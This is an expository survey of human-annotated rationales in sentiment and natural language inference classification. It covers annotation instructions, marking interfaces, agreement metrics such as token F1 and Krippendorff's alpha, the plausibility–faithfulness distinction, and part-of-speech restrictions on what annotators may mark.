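# Human-annotated rationales for sentiment and inference classification: how they are marked, how agreement is measured, and how they compare with model explanations

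## What a rationale is and why people are asked to mark one

A rationale is the set of words in a text that a person marks as the reason for giving the text a label. Someone who reads a film review, calls it negative and underlines "the miserable pacing" has supplied a label and a rationale. Annotators, often students or paid online workers, provide the labels used to train a classifier, a program that sorts texts. The practice of asking them for rationales too goes back to *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), who hoped that a program would need fewer examples if people also marked the reason for each label. Researchers have since also compared rationales with the words that seem to have driven a model's answer, using the overlap to measure the quality of the model's explanation.

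### The two tasks

Sentiment classification means deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. For example, the label for "This film is not funny and the jokes never land" is negative.

The words people name as reasons for a label can differ from the words that predict it, even when a program only counts words. In *Thumbs up?* (2002), Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan asked two graduate students to list good indicator words for film reviews, then classified 1,400 reviews by counting the words on each list. The lists got 58% and 64% right, where guessing gets 50%. A third list, which the researchers drew up after looking at word frequencies in the reviews themselves, reached 69% with only fourteen items, including "still" and the question mark, which hardly anyone would have named unprompted. Some reviews also contain few words that an annotator could mark as reasons. "How could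 anyone sit through this movie?" is plainly negative but contains no word that is negative on its own.

Natural language inference (NLI) starts from two sentences. The task is to decide whether the first, the premise, entails the second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open (the "neutral" label). Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected some 570,000 such pairs by showing workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asking for new captions that were definitely true, possibly true and definitely false. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions offered these examples:

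| Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

The last label holds only if both sentences describe the same scene, an assumption that comes from the photograph. Otherwise, dogs could be in a field while other pets sit on a couch. Five people labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and even with that assumption, all five agreed on only 58% of them, although at least three agreed on 98%. An annotator who marks reasons for a label may therefore be defending a label she would not have chosen.

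### Marks and free-text explanations

In its simplest form a rationale is a yes or a no for every token, a token being the unit that the annotator marks or the program scores (usually a word, sometimes a piece of one). Here is one possible marking of the example sentence, with 1 for yes:

| This | film | is | not | funny | and | the | jokes | never | land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
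| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Another annotator might add "jokes", or stop after "not funny". *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) applies the same coding to sentence pairs, using a single row of zeros and ones that covers both premise and hypothesis.

Each mark applies to a specific position in the text. *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, a survey by Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), gives the example "I had great expectations, but this was not a great movie", where it matters which "great" someone marks. Each mark also supports a particular label. When two of Zaidan's annotators disagreed about whether a review was favourable, they sometimes marked overlapping words for opposite conclusions. One such passage, which could support either label, began "Even with its numerous flaws,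 the movie all comes together".

Most human rationales are binary, meaning each word is either marked or not. Researchers can get a finer scale by pooling several annotators' marks, so that a word marked by 70% of them gets 0.7. Some have also let people mark words that are evidence against the label.

A free-text explanation is a reason in the explainer's own words. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of human explanations, uses an NLI pair to show how this differs from marking words in the text. In the premise, a white race dog runs on a track. In the hypothesis, it runs around his yard. The pair is labeled a contradiction, and the free-text explanation is "A race track is not usually in someone's yard." Marking "track" and "yard" would locate the contradiction but could not explain it, because the fact that explains it appears in neither sentence.

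One can turn such an explanation into marks, but this loses information. *Supervising Model Attention* gives a 1 to every word of the pair that also occurs in the explanation, except very common words. In the race dog example, this rule would mark "track", "yard" and both occurrences of "race", even though "race" describes the dog in the pair. It would leave out "not usually", which the reasoning depends on.

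Annotators cannot mark a rationale when the reason for a label is that something is missing. Wiegreffe and Marasović give the example of a collection of online comments, some of which are labelled "no personal attack". The reason for that label is the absence of abuse, so there are no particular words to mark.

Researchers do not agree on terms. Herrewijnen and colleagues use "rationale" for both marked words and free text, calling the first extractive and the second abstractive. Others use it only for marked words, the sense that matters for measuring overlap. Some prefer "highlight", because "rationale" suggests human intentions that a program does not have. Sun, for instance, calls the two kinds "highlight explanations" and "natural language explanations" in the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

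### Measuring overlap

Once rationales are represented as sets of tokens, we can compare two of them by counting tokens. Let A be the reference rationale, such as one marked by an annotator, and let B be the rationale we compare with it, from another annotator or a model. We write |A| for the number of tokens in A and |A ∩ B| for the number in both A and B.

precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|

recall = |A ∩ B| / |A|

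token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of B's tokens that are also in A, recall is the share of A's tokens that are also in B, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low. Suppose A is the marking in the table above ("not", "funny", "never", "land") and B consists of "film", "not" and "funny". They share two tokens, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/4, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. If A and B are swapped, precision and recall trade values but F1 stays the same, so F1 is convenient for comparing two annotators when neither is the authority.

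F1 can be misleading. If B is the whole ten-word sentence because the annotator made no selection, recall is 1, precision is 0.4, and F1 is 4/7, the same score as the annotator whose marking included "not funny". Chance-corrected agreement counts only the agreement beyond what random marking would give. Researchers measure it with Cohen's kappa for two annotators or Krippendorff's alpha for any number.

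F1 can also be too harsh. If one annotator marks only "not funny" and another marks only "never land", both have given a good reason for the label, but their F1 is zero.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities of an explanation of a model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process.

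A crude classifier might learn, from an accident of its training data, to answer "negative" whenever a review contains the word "film". It would label the example sentence correctly. An explanation that marked "not funny" and "never land" would be plausible, because it would convince almost any reader, but unfaithful, because the classifier didn't use those words. Marking only "film" would be faithful but implausible, because nobody would accept that word as a reason for disliking a comedy.

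Jacovi and Goldberg's paper also describes a less artificial case, in which an extra component learns from human explanations to write a justification after the model has answered. It will therefore tend to produce justifications that people find convincing, but nothing ties them to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, might mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that situation. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue, since an explanation can be convincing whether or not the model is right.

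Jacovi and Goldberg argue that we can't find out whether an explanation is faithful by asking people, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also reject testing faithfulness by checking whether people make better decisions with the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

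Sun calls agreement with human highlights a proxy for plausibility. It measures whether the words in a model's explanation resemble those a person marked, which is narrower than whether a person would find them convincing, as the pair "not funny" and "never land" shows. Faithfulness has no comparable reference because nobody can observe the model's decision process directly. The existing tests of faithfulness rest on different assumptions, and Sun describes their validation as an open problem.

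### From teaching aid to yardstick

In 2007, Zaidan and colleagues used rationales to train a classifier more efficiently. The classifier represented each review by which of 17,744 words and punctuation marks it contained. A label alone doesn't show which of these were responsible for it, but rationales narrow the possibilities. They deleted a marked phrase from a review and required the classifier to be less confident of the label for the shortened text than for the original, which raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. Three of the four annotators needed only about twice as long to provide a label with rationales as a label alone, presumably because they had to find the reasons anyway to choose the label. The fourth needed more than four times as long.

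Other purposes followed. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues names five for which researchers have collected human rationales:

- Improving a model's performance, as in the 2007 work, or steering it away from accidental patterns in its training data.
- Insight into the task. In one legal dataset the marks separated annotators who reasoned holistically from those who gave the bare minimum, and marks can also show why two people chose different labels.
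- Better data. People make fewer labelling mistakes when they have to give a reason, and a strange rationale is a warning that the label may be careless.
- Generating new data, for example by cutting the marked words out of a text, by keeping nothing else, or by combining marked passages from several texts.
- Serving as "gold rationales", the reference against which researchers judge a model's explanations.

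Wiegreffe and Marasović add a use that the list does not separate out, which is training models to produce explanations of their own.

Checking model explanations, the last purpose on the survey's list, became a common reason for collecting rationales only late. A companion table to the survey, hosted by Utrecht University, lists why each dataset was collected. No dataset from before 2018 is listed as collected to check model explanations, but from 2020 on, the most common aim is to provide gold rationales for this purpose. Individual comparisons were made earlier, including one from 2008 that the survey cites, but they were a secondary concern.

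*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) made it routine to compare model explanations with human rationales. The benchmark put seven existing datasets with human rationales into one format and provided standard scores, including token F1. It tested faithfulness separately because, as DeYoung and colleagues noted, agreement with people does not establish that the model relied on the marked words. One of the datasets was Zaidan's collection of film reviews, whose annotators had only had to mark enough to be convincing. Such rationales are fine for teaching a classifier, but when they are used to evaluate one, the model loses points for finding a good reason the annotator left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had people annotate some of the reviews again, marking all the supporting evidence.

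The comparison then spread to work on other subjects. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built the *GLUE-X* benchmark to test how language models handle text from sources they were not trained on. As a supplement, they had two people mark rationales in reviews from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon, and compared these with the words the models were sensitive to. They took the overlap to represent, "to some extent", the trust a model deserves, citing Jacovi and Goldberg. This stretches Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, since they insist that human judgement measures only plausibility.

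More recent work evaluates explanations from language models that are asked which words justify their answer. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) uses human rationales as the ground truth for how plausible these self-explanations are. But people no longer always mark the rationales themselves. For two of the datasets in *Learning to Explain* (2026), one of them on sentiment, a language model generated the rationales and two annotators verified a subset. This saves labour, but annotators may well approve words they would never have marked themselves, and the rationales are then no longer independent of the kind of system they are used to evaluate.

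## How annotators are told to mark sentiment, and how wording and interface change the result

Annotators who mark rationales themselves, instead of approving a language model's, need instructions on what counts as a reason and a tool for marking it. Published accounts often leave out these details. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) looked up how annotators had worked on the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark. For three datasets, they found out who the annotators were but not their exact instructions. For the other four, they found the instructions but not how the researchers had chosen the annotators.

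### Reading, labelling, marking and checking

In a typical project, an annotator reads the text, chooses or receives a label, and marks the words that justify it. The researchers then check the marks. Sen, Hartvigsen and colleagues collected the Yelp-HAT dataset (2020) this way. According to Worcester Polytechnic Institute's data page, *YELP-HAT Dataset*, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, judged whether a restaurant review was positive, negative or neither. They then highlighted the words that indicated the sentiment they had chosen. Three workers annotated each of 5,000 reviews.

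Studies differ in when annotators mark their reasons relative to choosing a label. Zaidan and colleagues let annotators highlight reasons as they noticed them. In *Explaining Why* (Sullivan, Brackenbury and colleagues, 2022), people chose the label on one screen and marked their reasons on the next. In *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, annotators checking factual claims marked words in five pieces of evidence before choosing a label. Someone who has already called a review negative will presumably search it for faults, while someone still undecided may mark praise as well. None of these studies compared the orders directly.

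Careless marks are harder to detect than careless labels. If one person out of five chooses a different label, that person may well have been careless, but even careful people mark different words. Chiang and Lee gave Mechanical Turk workers a short text with its correct label, asked them to mark at least one word, and warned them that empty answers would be rejected. On a set of commonsense questions, about 17% of answers were empty when workers needed an approval rate above 80% on past work. Raising the threshold to 95% cut this to about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word, or a random scatter of punctuation and words like "the". Hiring workers with the marketplace's "master" qualification did not solve the problem either. Chiang and Lee eventually set ten trial tasks and hand-picked the workers who spent a reasonable time on them and kept giving valid answers, while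 trying not to favour any one style of marking.

Other researchers check the marks themselves. For *An Interpretability Evaluation Benchmark for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022), annotators marked the words that allow a reader to guess a hidden part of a text. Senior annotators scored the marks and sent poor ones back for correction, and after three rounds the researchers threw out any that were still poor. The project on factual claims checked whether annotators agreed with their own earlier marks by slipping three texts from the trial batch into the last batch some weeks later. Self-agreement is a useful reference point because we can hardly expect two people to agree more closely than one person agrees with herself, but three texts are too few to measure it well.

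### Given labels, chosen labels and neutral texts

If researchers supply the label, every annotator marks evidence for the same label, so the marks are easier to compare. But some annotators must then justify a label they reject. In *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) gave five students the label but let them reverse it if they thought it was wrong.

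Zaidan and colleagues timed both arrangements on 150 film reviews, divided into three groups of 50. Annotators only chose a label for the first group, marked reasons for a label they were given for the second, and chose a label and marked reasons for the third. Two paid students did this under controlled conditions, after two of the researchers had done it in a looser pilot. The table gives their times in seconds per kilobyte of text (roughly a thousand characters).

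| Annotator | Label only | Reasons for a given label | Label and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 15 | 24 | 24 |
| Student 2 | 7 | 32 | 30 |
| Researcher 1 | 9 | 15 | 17 |
| Researcher 2 | 25 | 38 | 61 |

Supplying the label saved the students no time, presumably because anyone looking for reasons has to read the review and by then usually knows whether it is favourable. Only the second researcher saved much time. The second student took more than four times as long when marking reasons as well as labelling, because this student labelled quickly, at 28 seconds per review against the other student's 62, and marked twice as many passages. Each marked passage took the second student about 12 seconds, against 20 for the other.

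When annotators chose the label themselves, they matched the reference label on 92% to 97% of the reviews. On the rest, the words they marked can support the opposite label. One review in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment retells the plot of a film about a giant praying mantis, calls its special effects crude, and adds that "for a ten year old boy in 1957 this was very memorable". The dataset labels it negative, presumably because the reviewer gave the film a low rating. Participants chose their own labels, and in the last phase of the experiment at least 17 of 18 people in each of the three groups marked "memorable", which makes sense only as a reason for calling the review positive. If the researchers had supplied the negative label, the same people would have found little to mark except "crude".

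Neutral texts are hard to annotate under both arrangements because nobody can mark the absence of an opinion. Most researchers avoid them. Zaidan and colleagues used only reviews with fairly high or fairly low ratings. Bao and colleagues left out hotel reviews with the middle rating of 3, and beer reviews rated between 0.4 and 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chiang and Lee picked only texts whose label was easy to see. Workers on Yelp-HAT could answer "neither", but it is unclear which words they should then have highlighted. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) handles the label "none" by convention, training its model as though a person had marked every word equally. That may work for training, but marking every word gives no reason for the label, so there would be nothing to compare with a model's selection.

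Mixed texts have the opposite problem, since they contain reasons for both labels. One example in WPI begins "Food is good, but service terrible". If an annotator chooses "negative" and marks only the reasons for that label, the rationale omits the praise for the food.

### The 2007 guidelines

Zaidan and colleagues told annotators to justify a positive label by highlighting "the most important words and phrases that would tell someone to see the movie", and a negative label by highlighting those that would tell someone not to see it. Annotators were therefore marking support for the reviewer's recommendation, which is not quite the same as the tone of the review. Some reviewers complain for most of their text and still recommend the film.

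On the question of how much to mark, the guidelines were relaxed. Annotators had to give convincing support for the label but did not need to go out of their way to mark everything. Anyone who kept going back to a paragraph for more reasons was probably doing too much. They could also skim a plot summary, even if that meant missing something. The examples of positive rationales included:

- "you will enjoy the hell out of American Pie"
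- "the romance was enchanting"

Among the negative ones were:

- "A woman in peril. A confrontation. An explosion. The end. Yawn. Yawn. Yawn."
- "don't go see this movie"

Someone looking only for adjectives of praise and blame would miss several of these. Annotators probably learned as much from the examples as from the definition, because the examples show that a reason can be a joke, a piece of advice or a whole clause.

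The relaxed guidelines suited the goal of training a classifier with little annotation effort. One of the researchers marked 1,800 reviews, averaging between eight and nine passages in each. When only half of the 1,600 training reviews had marks, the classifier's accuracy fell by just half a percentage point. Keeping a random fraction of the marks in every review worked about as well as keeping all the marks in a fraction of the reviews, so an annotator who overlooks some reasons does little harm to training. Zaidan and colleagues suspected that such an annotator might even be preferable, since the reasons people notice first may be the most useful, but they could not test this by deleting marks at random.

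The guidelines left a lot to the annotators' judgement, and their marking varied. The four people in the timing study averaged between 5 and 11 marked passages per review. Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, recruited six more people under the same procedure and treated the differences as personal styles. They fitted a statistical model to each annotator's habits, such as how readily the person began a mark, how long the marks ran, and whether they stopped at punctuation. They then used the models to predict new marks by four annotators. For each of the four, the person's own model did at least as well as any other annotator's, although the other annotators' models still did much better than a crude baseline. The marks therefore partly reflect the annotator's habits, and a dataset marked by one person reflects that person's habits throughout.

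### All of them, just enough, or only what you would miss

Later researchers set different targets, and Sen and colleagues wanted annotators to mark every reason for the label. Sullivan and colleagues quote Sen's instruction as a request for "ALL words and phrases" that would suggest the label. The survey by Herrewijnen and colleagues quotes it in two other wordings, and the dataset's page leaves out the word "all". The difference matters because users of the data can treat an unmarked word as one the annotators rejected only if the annotators were asked to mark everything.

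Bao and colleagues instead asked for marks that were "short and coherent, yet sufficient" to support the label. Their student annotators judged only one aspect of each review, such as a beer's aroma or a hotel's location. On average, they marked between 13 and 21 words in reviews of 125 to 157 words, or roughly 9% to 17% of the text. The marks were not always minimal. One passage marked for a hotel's cleanliness, "not the cleanest rooms but bed was clean and so was bathroom", contains both a complaint and a partial retraction of it.

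Neither target gives annotators a test for deciding whether to mark a particular word. Chiang and Lee tried to supply one by asking workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the label. They compared this with six vaguer instructions on 100 sentences from SST-2, a dataset of short film-review texts. Four of the six asked for either "words" or "parts" that either "support" the sentiment or are "critical for predicting" it. The other two used the "parts that support" wording and added four worked examples, with either single words or longer phrases marked. Three of the hand-picked workers marked each sentence under each instruction. In the table, stop words are very common words such as "the" and "is".

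| Instruction | Words marked | Stop words among the marks |
|---|---|---|
| Words that support the sentiment | 36% | 21% |
| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 17% |
| Parts that support it | 32% | 24% |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 27% |
| Words whose removal would lower your confidence | 21% | 10% |
| Parts that support it, with single-word examples | 36% | 24% |
| Parts that support it, with phrase examples | 45% | 28% |

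The four vague wordings show no pattern. Workers did not mark more when the instruction mentioned "parts", probably because nobody had explained how a part differs from a word. Phrase examples led to longer marks than single-word examples. Under the removal test, workers marked the least and agreed with each other the most. Examples did not raise agreement, which surprised Chiang and Lee.

Chiang and Lee repeated the experiment with 100 commonsense questions. The removal test again gave the shortest marks, but most of their earlier findings about agreement did not hold. Workers generally agreed fairly well on these questions. Chiang and Lee attributed this to the shorter texts and to common sense being more widely shared than taste in films.

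The removal test would also be awkward for longer texts. If a review makes ten criticisms, deleting any single word will hardly change a reader's confidence that it is negative, so an annotator who took the instruction literally would mark nothing. The test works best on a sentence in which one or two words express the whole opinion.

### Six instructions and almost no difference

Sullivan and colleagues tested the wording on many more people, and also varied the marking tool. They recruited 332 participants in the United States and Britain through Prolific, a website for online studies, and paid each $10 for about half an hour. All participants worked on the same ten IMDb reviews in the same order: two very positive, two very negative, two long, two short and two ambiguous ones that mostly described the film. They first saw a tutorial and answered two practice questions. Nobody took part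 in more than one of the three phases, and the results for each version of the task come from 18 people.

In the first phase, with 119 participants, only the instructions differed. There were six versions:

- a plain baseline, asking for the most important words and phrases that suggest the label;
- the baseline plus a request to select only what would suggest the same sentiment in other reviews;
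- the baseline plus a target of 10% to 20% of the words;
- the same target with a counter on the screen showing the current percentage;
- the 2007 wording about telling someone to see the film;
- the wording from Sen and colleagues, with its capitalised "ALL".

The median participant marked between 8.7% and 13.4% of the words, depending on the version, and the differences between versions were not statistically significant. Individual participants differed far more. Under the 2007 wording, a quarter of them marked less than 8.8% of the words and another quarter marked more than 18.2%.

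Wording may still have an effect. The highest median is 1.5 times the lowest. With 18 people per version and a standard deviation between people of 4 to 7 percentage points, a real difference of three or four points could easily go undetected. But an effect of that size would also be hard to distinguish from chance variation in who takes part. When Sullivan and colleagues reused the 2007 wording with new people in the third phase, the median was 14.2%, above the whole range from the first phase.

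They also counted how many of the 18 participants marked each word in the ten reviews, and correlated these counts between versions. The correlations were between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect match. With three randomly chosen people from each version instead of all 18, the correlations fell to between 0.56 and 0.65. A researcher who tested two instructions on three annotators each could therefore easily mistake a difference between people for an effect of the wording.

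Chiang and Lee found that marks made under different instructions mostly agreed poorly, and took this as a sign that instructions change the result. That conclusion calls for caution, because they had only three workers per sentence, and under the vague instructions agreement was also low among workers who had read the same wording. They have better evidence that instructions change how much workers mark. The share of marked words changed when the instruction contained a new test or new examples, but showed no pattern when one vague phrase replaced another. The larger experiment's result is compatible with this, because most of its six versions were also variations on a vague request. The capitalised "ALL" is harder to explain, because it set a different target and still made no significant difference. Perhaps people who have marked what struck them feel they have marked everything.

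Herrewijnen and colleagues cite both experiments as evidence that instructions greatly affect the form and completeness of human rationales. The larger experiment supports this only if "instructions" includes the marking tool and the choice between words and phrases.

### Clicking instead of dragging

In the first phase, participants could click on single words or drag the mouse across several at once. In the third phase, which had 88 participants, Sullivan and colleagues disabled dragging for some of them. These participants could still mark the same words, but had to click each one. The median share of text marked fell from 14.2% to 5.7%. It fell slightly further, to 4.5%, in another click-only group whose instructions asked for "words" instead of "words and phrases".

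People mostly left out context. All 18 participants in each of these groups marked "worst" in "worst movie I have seen". Half of those who could drag marked the whole phrase, compared with three in the group that had to click and one in the group that clicked on "words". Ten people in the group that had to click marked "worst" without "movie". In "This movie is so bad", most people who could drag marked at least "so bad", while most of the others marked only "bad". At the end of the same short review, the reviewer says the film is worth watching only if every other film on earth had been destroyed. Most people who had to click marked only "destroyed" here, which on its own gives no information about the film.

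The mix of word types changed too. With dragging, 26.9% of the marked words were nouns, 17.8% verbs and 17.1% adjectives. In the group that clicked on "words", 37.4% were adjectives, 22.3% nouns and 19.4% verbs. Adjectives made up a larger share because clicking was more laborious and people cut back on them proportionally less than on other words. They marked 22.0% of all the adjectives in the reviews, compared with 31.3% with dragging, but at most 6.7% of any other part of speech, compared with 10.3% to 25.1%. A benchmark such as GLUE-X explicitly allows marks on only four classes of word, but a tool can have a similar effect unintentionally.

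Sullivan and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Participants agreed unanimously on the labels for six of the ten reviews, and alpha was at least 0.8 for the others. They agreed less on the marks, where alpha averaged between 0.28 and 0.35 for each version in the first two phases. Nearly everyone marked a few words like "worst", but the other marks were scattered. The group that clicked on "words" had the highest average, 0.38.

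Removing dragging did not by itself raise agreement in Sullivan and colleagues' experiment. The group that had to click but still looked for "words and phrases" reached only 0.29, no better than people who could drag in the earlier phases. Agreement rose only when the instruction changed to "words". Sullivan and colleagues suggest that researchers who want consistent marks may do best to leave out dragging, but no group could drag while looking for "words", so the experiment cannot show whether the change in wording would have been enough by itself.

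Agreement rises much further when annotators start from the same suggested words. In *Learning to Explain*, two people checked rationales that a language model had produced for SST-2 sentences, and they reached an alpha of 0.84. The paper attributes this to clear sentiment words such as "excellent" and "terrible". That can't be the whole explanation, because Chiang and Lee's workers marked sentences from the same dataset from scratch and varied widely under most instructions. The two settings also differ in other ways, so the gap does not measure the effect of checking instead of marking. Still, people who approve or correct the same suggestions will naturally agree more than people who start with unmarked text.

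### Reasons for the label not chosen

When annotators mark reasons only for the label they chose, they leave out the other side of a mixed review. Sullivan and colleagues therefore had some of the 125 participants in their second phase mark twice. Someone who had called a review positive marked the reasons for that, then anything that might suggest it was negative. The median participant marked 10.3% to 12.9% of the words for the chosen label and another 3.5% to 4.8% for the opposite one. Agreement was lower on the reasons for the opposite label, with alpha between 0.19 and 0.26.

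Not all of these extra marks reveal mixed feelings. Under two of the three instructions, over 70% of participants marked the same word for both labels at least once. This often happened with negation, as when people marked "not very interesting" as a reason for the negative label and then "interesting" as a reason for the positive one. The reviewer had not found anything interesting, so the second mark reflects what the word would mean without the negation. In the very negative short review, seven people in each of two groups marked "Madsen fans" as a sign of a positive opinion, although the reviewer was warning those fans to stay away. Researchers who want to know whether a review contains real praise would have to separate such marks from the rest.

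### The cost in time

Marking reasons for the chosen label took about 2.5 times as long as labelling alone, and marking reasons for both sides took about 3.8 times as long. Herrewijnen and colleagues understate this result by listing the experiment among those in which the time "at most doubles". The ratio varied so much between the four annotators of the 2007 study that a single multiplier is a rough guide at best. People who had to click finished sooner than people who could drag, but they marked far fewer words.

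Given the 2.5-fold cost, Sullivan and colleagues conclude that rationales are worth collecting for training if they help more than 2.5 times as many plain labels would. This rule can be tested against a result from Bao and colleagues, who trained a classifier on 200 hotel reviews with rationales. A classifier without rationales needed 800, 1,900 or 3,100 labelled reviews to do as well, depending on the aspect, which is about 4 to 15 times as many. However, the classifier trained with rationales had also learned from many thousands of beer reviews, so the rationales alone do not account for the difference.

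### How far ten reviews can carry general advice

The comparison between groups is the strongest part of the experiment. Sullivan and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions and gave everyone the same texts, so differences between the reviews cannot explain why people marked less without dragging. The drop was also large, and its likely cause, the effort of clicking each word separately, is not specific to film reviews, so the effect is unlikely to reverse on product reviews or news articles.

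Its size may depend on which reviews were chosen. The share of marked words is a percentage of all 2,254 words in the ten reviews, and the two long reviews account for about half of those. One of the two is largely an essay on film history and whether lists of great films are elitist, and it contains little that anyone would mark. Other reviews could easily have given a different figure from the roughly 12% that participants often marked. On the short SST-2 texts, Chiang and Lee's workers marked between 21% and 45%. Removing dragging would presumably also matter less on those texts, because there are so few words to click on.

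The agreement figures also depend on which reviews were selected. Alpha tended to be highest for short reviews and lowest for long and ambiguous ones, so an average over ten hand-picked reviews partly reflects how many of each kind the researchers picked. Sullivan and colleagues note that the prominence of adjectives may be specific to sentiment. Having 18 people per group makes the counts for these ten reviews fairly stable, but it cannot make up for the small number of reviews.

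The experiment is good evidence for publishing the marking tool along with the instructions, since a detail of the tool that few papers mention more than halved the amount people marked. It is much weaker evidence that wording can be ignored, because it didn't include a concrete test like the one about removing words.

It also makes a case for using several annotators, because the results for three people differed so much from those for 18. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) makes a similar recommendation after comparing ways to combine several people's marks on posts from HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. It concludes that keeping every word that any annotator marked is better than relying on one annotator, who might mark too few words. That advice is for training a model, where a few unnecessary words do little harm. If the marks were used to evaluate a model's explanations,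 each unnecessary word would count as a reason the model should have found.

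## Which parts of speech may be marked

Instructions can also rule out some words. For the GLUE-X benchmark, Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 6,000 reviews each from IMDb, Yelp and Amazon. Two annotators, guided by instructions and examples, marked rationales in these reviews and could choose only adjectives, adverbs, nouns and verbs. Each rationale also had to carry complete meaning, so annotators could not mark "funny" alone in "not funny".

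Few researchers restrict which parts of speech annotators may mark. Utrecht University's companion table gives the instructions for more than twenty datasets, including Yelp-HAT, and none of them mentions parts of speech. Yang and colleagues don't give a reason for the rule in their description of the annotation, or say whether annotators relied on their own knowledge of grammar or a program enforced it.

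### What the rule is for

The four permitted classes are the ones linguists usually call content words. Most other words are function words, such as "the", "of" and "and", which give a sentence its grammatical structure but have little meaning of their own. *Improving Natural Language Processing Tasks with Human Gaze-Guided Neural Attention* (2020), which uses data on readers' eye movements, makes the same division and counts numbers as function words. It treats longer looking time as a sign that a word is more informative, and reports that readers look longer at content words.

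The rule is probably meant to exclude function words, which annotators often mark differently even when they agree about the reason. Suppose a review calls a film "a waste of an evening". One annotator marks the whole phrase, and another marks only "waste" and "evening". The second annotator has marked two of the first's five words, so F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57. Without the function words, the two rationales are identical and F1 is 1. Such differences are probably common, since Chiang and Lee's workers often marked stop words. The rule may therefore explain part of the high agreement in GLUE-X, where F1 was between 0.84 and 0.87.

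The part-of-speech rule does little to identify the reason for a label. Yang and colleagues explain that deleting "movie" from "This movie was so unbelievably bad" should not change a robust model's answer, but the rule would let an annotator mark "movie" because it is a noun. If "was" counts as a verb, the rule excludes only "This" from the sentence.

### Negation, contrast, exclamations and scores

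Some excluded words can reverse an opinion, and a few express one by themselves. Identifying them requires definitions of the word classes. *Part-of-Speech Tagging Guidelines for the Penn Treebank Project* (Santorini, 1990) provides a widely used set, written for people labelling every word in a large collection of English texts with its part of speech.

Santorini classes "no" as a determiner, like "the", so "no charm" would shrink to "charm". "Without" is normally a preposition, so "without a single laugh" would shrink to "single laugh". Neither remainder shows that the review is negative. "Nothing" and "none" can still be marked because they are nouns. So can "without" when no object follows, as in "we'll have to do without", because it is then an adverb. Santorini treats "no one" as a determiner and a noun, so "no one laughed" would become "one laughed", but the hyphenated "no-one" is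 a single noun and can be marked.

"But" is usually a conjunction, so the rule excludes it too. In "The acting is fine but the film is dull", "but" alone is hardly a reason for the negative label, although it suggests that the second clause matters more. "However" can signal the same thing, and annotators could mark it because it is an adverb.

The GLUE-X rule also excludes interjections such as "wow". The first laptop review sentence in the training data for *Investigating the Saliency of Sentiment Expressions in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Wagner and Foster, 2023) is "All I can say is W-O-W", and its entire human rationale is "W-O-W". Under the GLUE-X rule, an annotator would have nothing sensible to mark in that sentence. The "Yawn. Yawn. Yawn." in Zaidan's guidelines could be marked only if the annotator read "yawn" as a noun or a verb.

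Ratings are harder to classify. Santorini does not discuss film scores, but she treats the result of a game as an adjective in "a 50–3 victory" and as an adverb in "They won 50–3". By analogy, "10/10" could be kept in "a 10/10 film", while the same score standing alone at the end of a review would presumably be classed as a number and excluded. "Five stars" and "one star" would be reduced to "stars" and "star", losing the numbers that express the opinion.

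In a long review this may do little harm, because an annotator who cannot mark "without a single laugh" will probably find another reason to mark. In a one-sentence review, it can remove the whole rationale. It also puts the two GLUE-X requirements in conflict, since "no charm" has complete meaning only with "no", which the annotator is not allowed to mark.

### "Not" in two tag sets

A rule that permits adverbs may still exclude "not", depending on the tag set. Santorini classes "not", "n't" and "never" as adverbs. Universal Dependencies, a project that applies one set of tags to many languages, classes "never" as an adverb but English "not" as a particle, which its page *PART* defines as a function word that has meaning only together with another word or phrase.

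The example sentence from the first section therefore gets different tags under the two schemes:

| Tag set | This | film | is | not | funny | and | the | jokes | never | land |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | determiner | noun | verb | adverb | adjective | conjunction | determiner | noun | adverb | verb |
| Universal Dependencies | determiner | noun | auxiliary | particle | adjective | conjunction | determiner | noun | adverb | verb |

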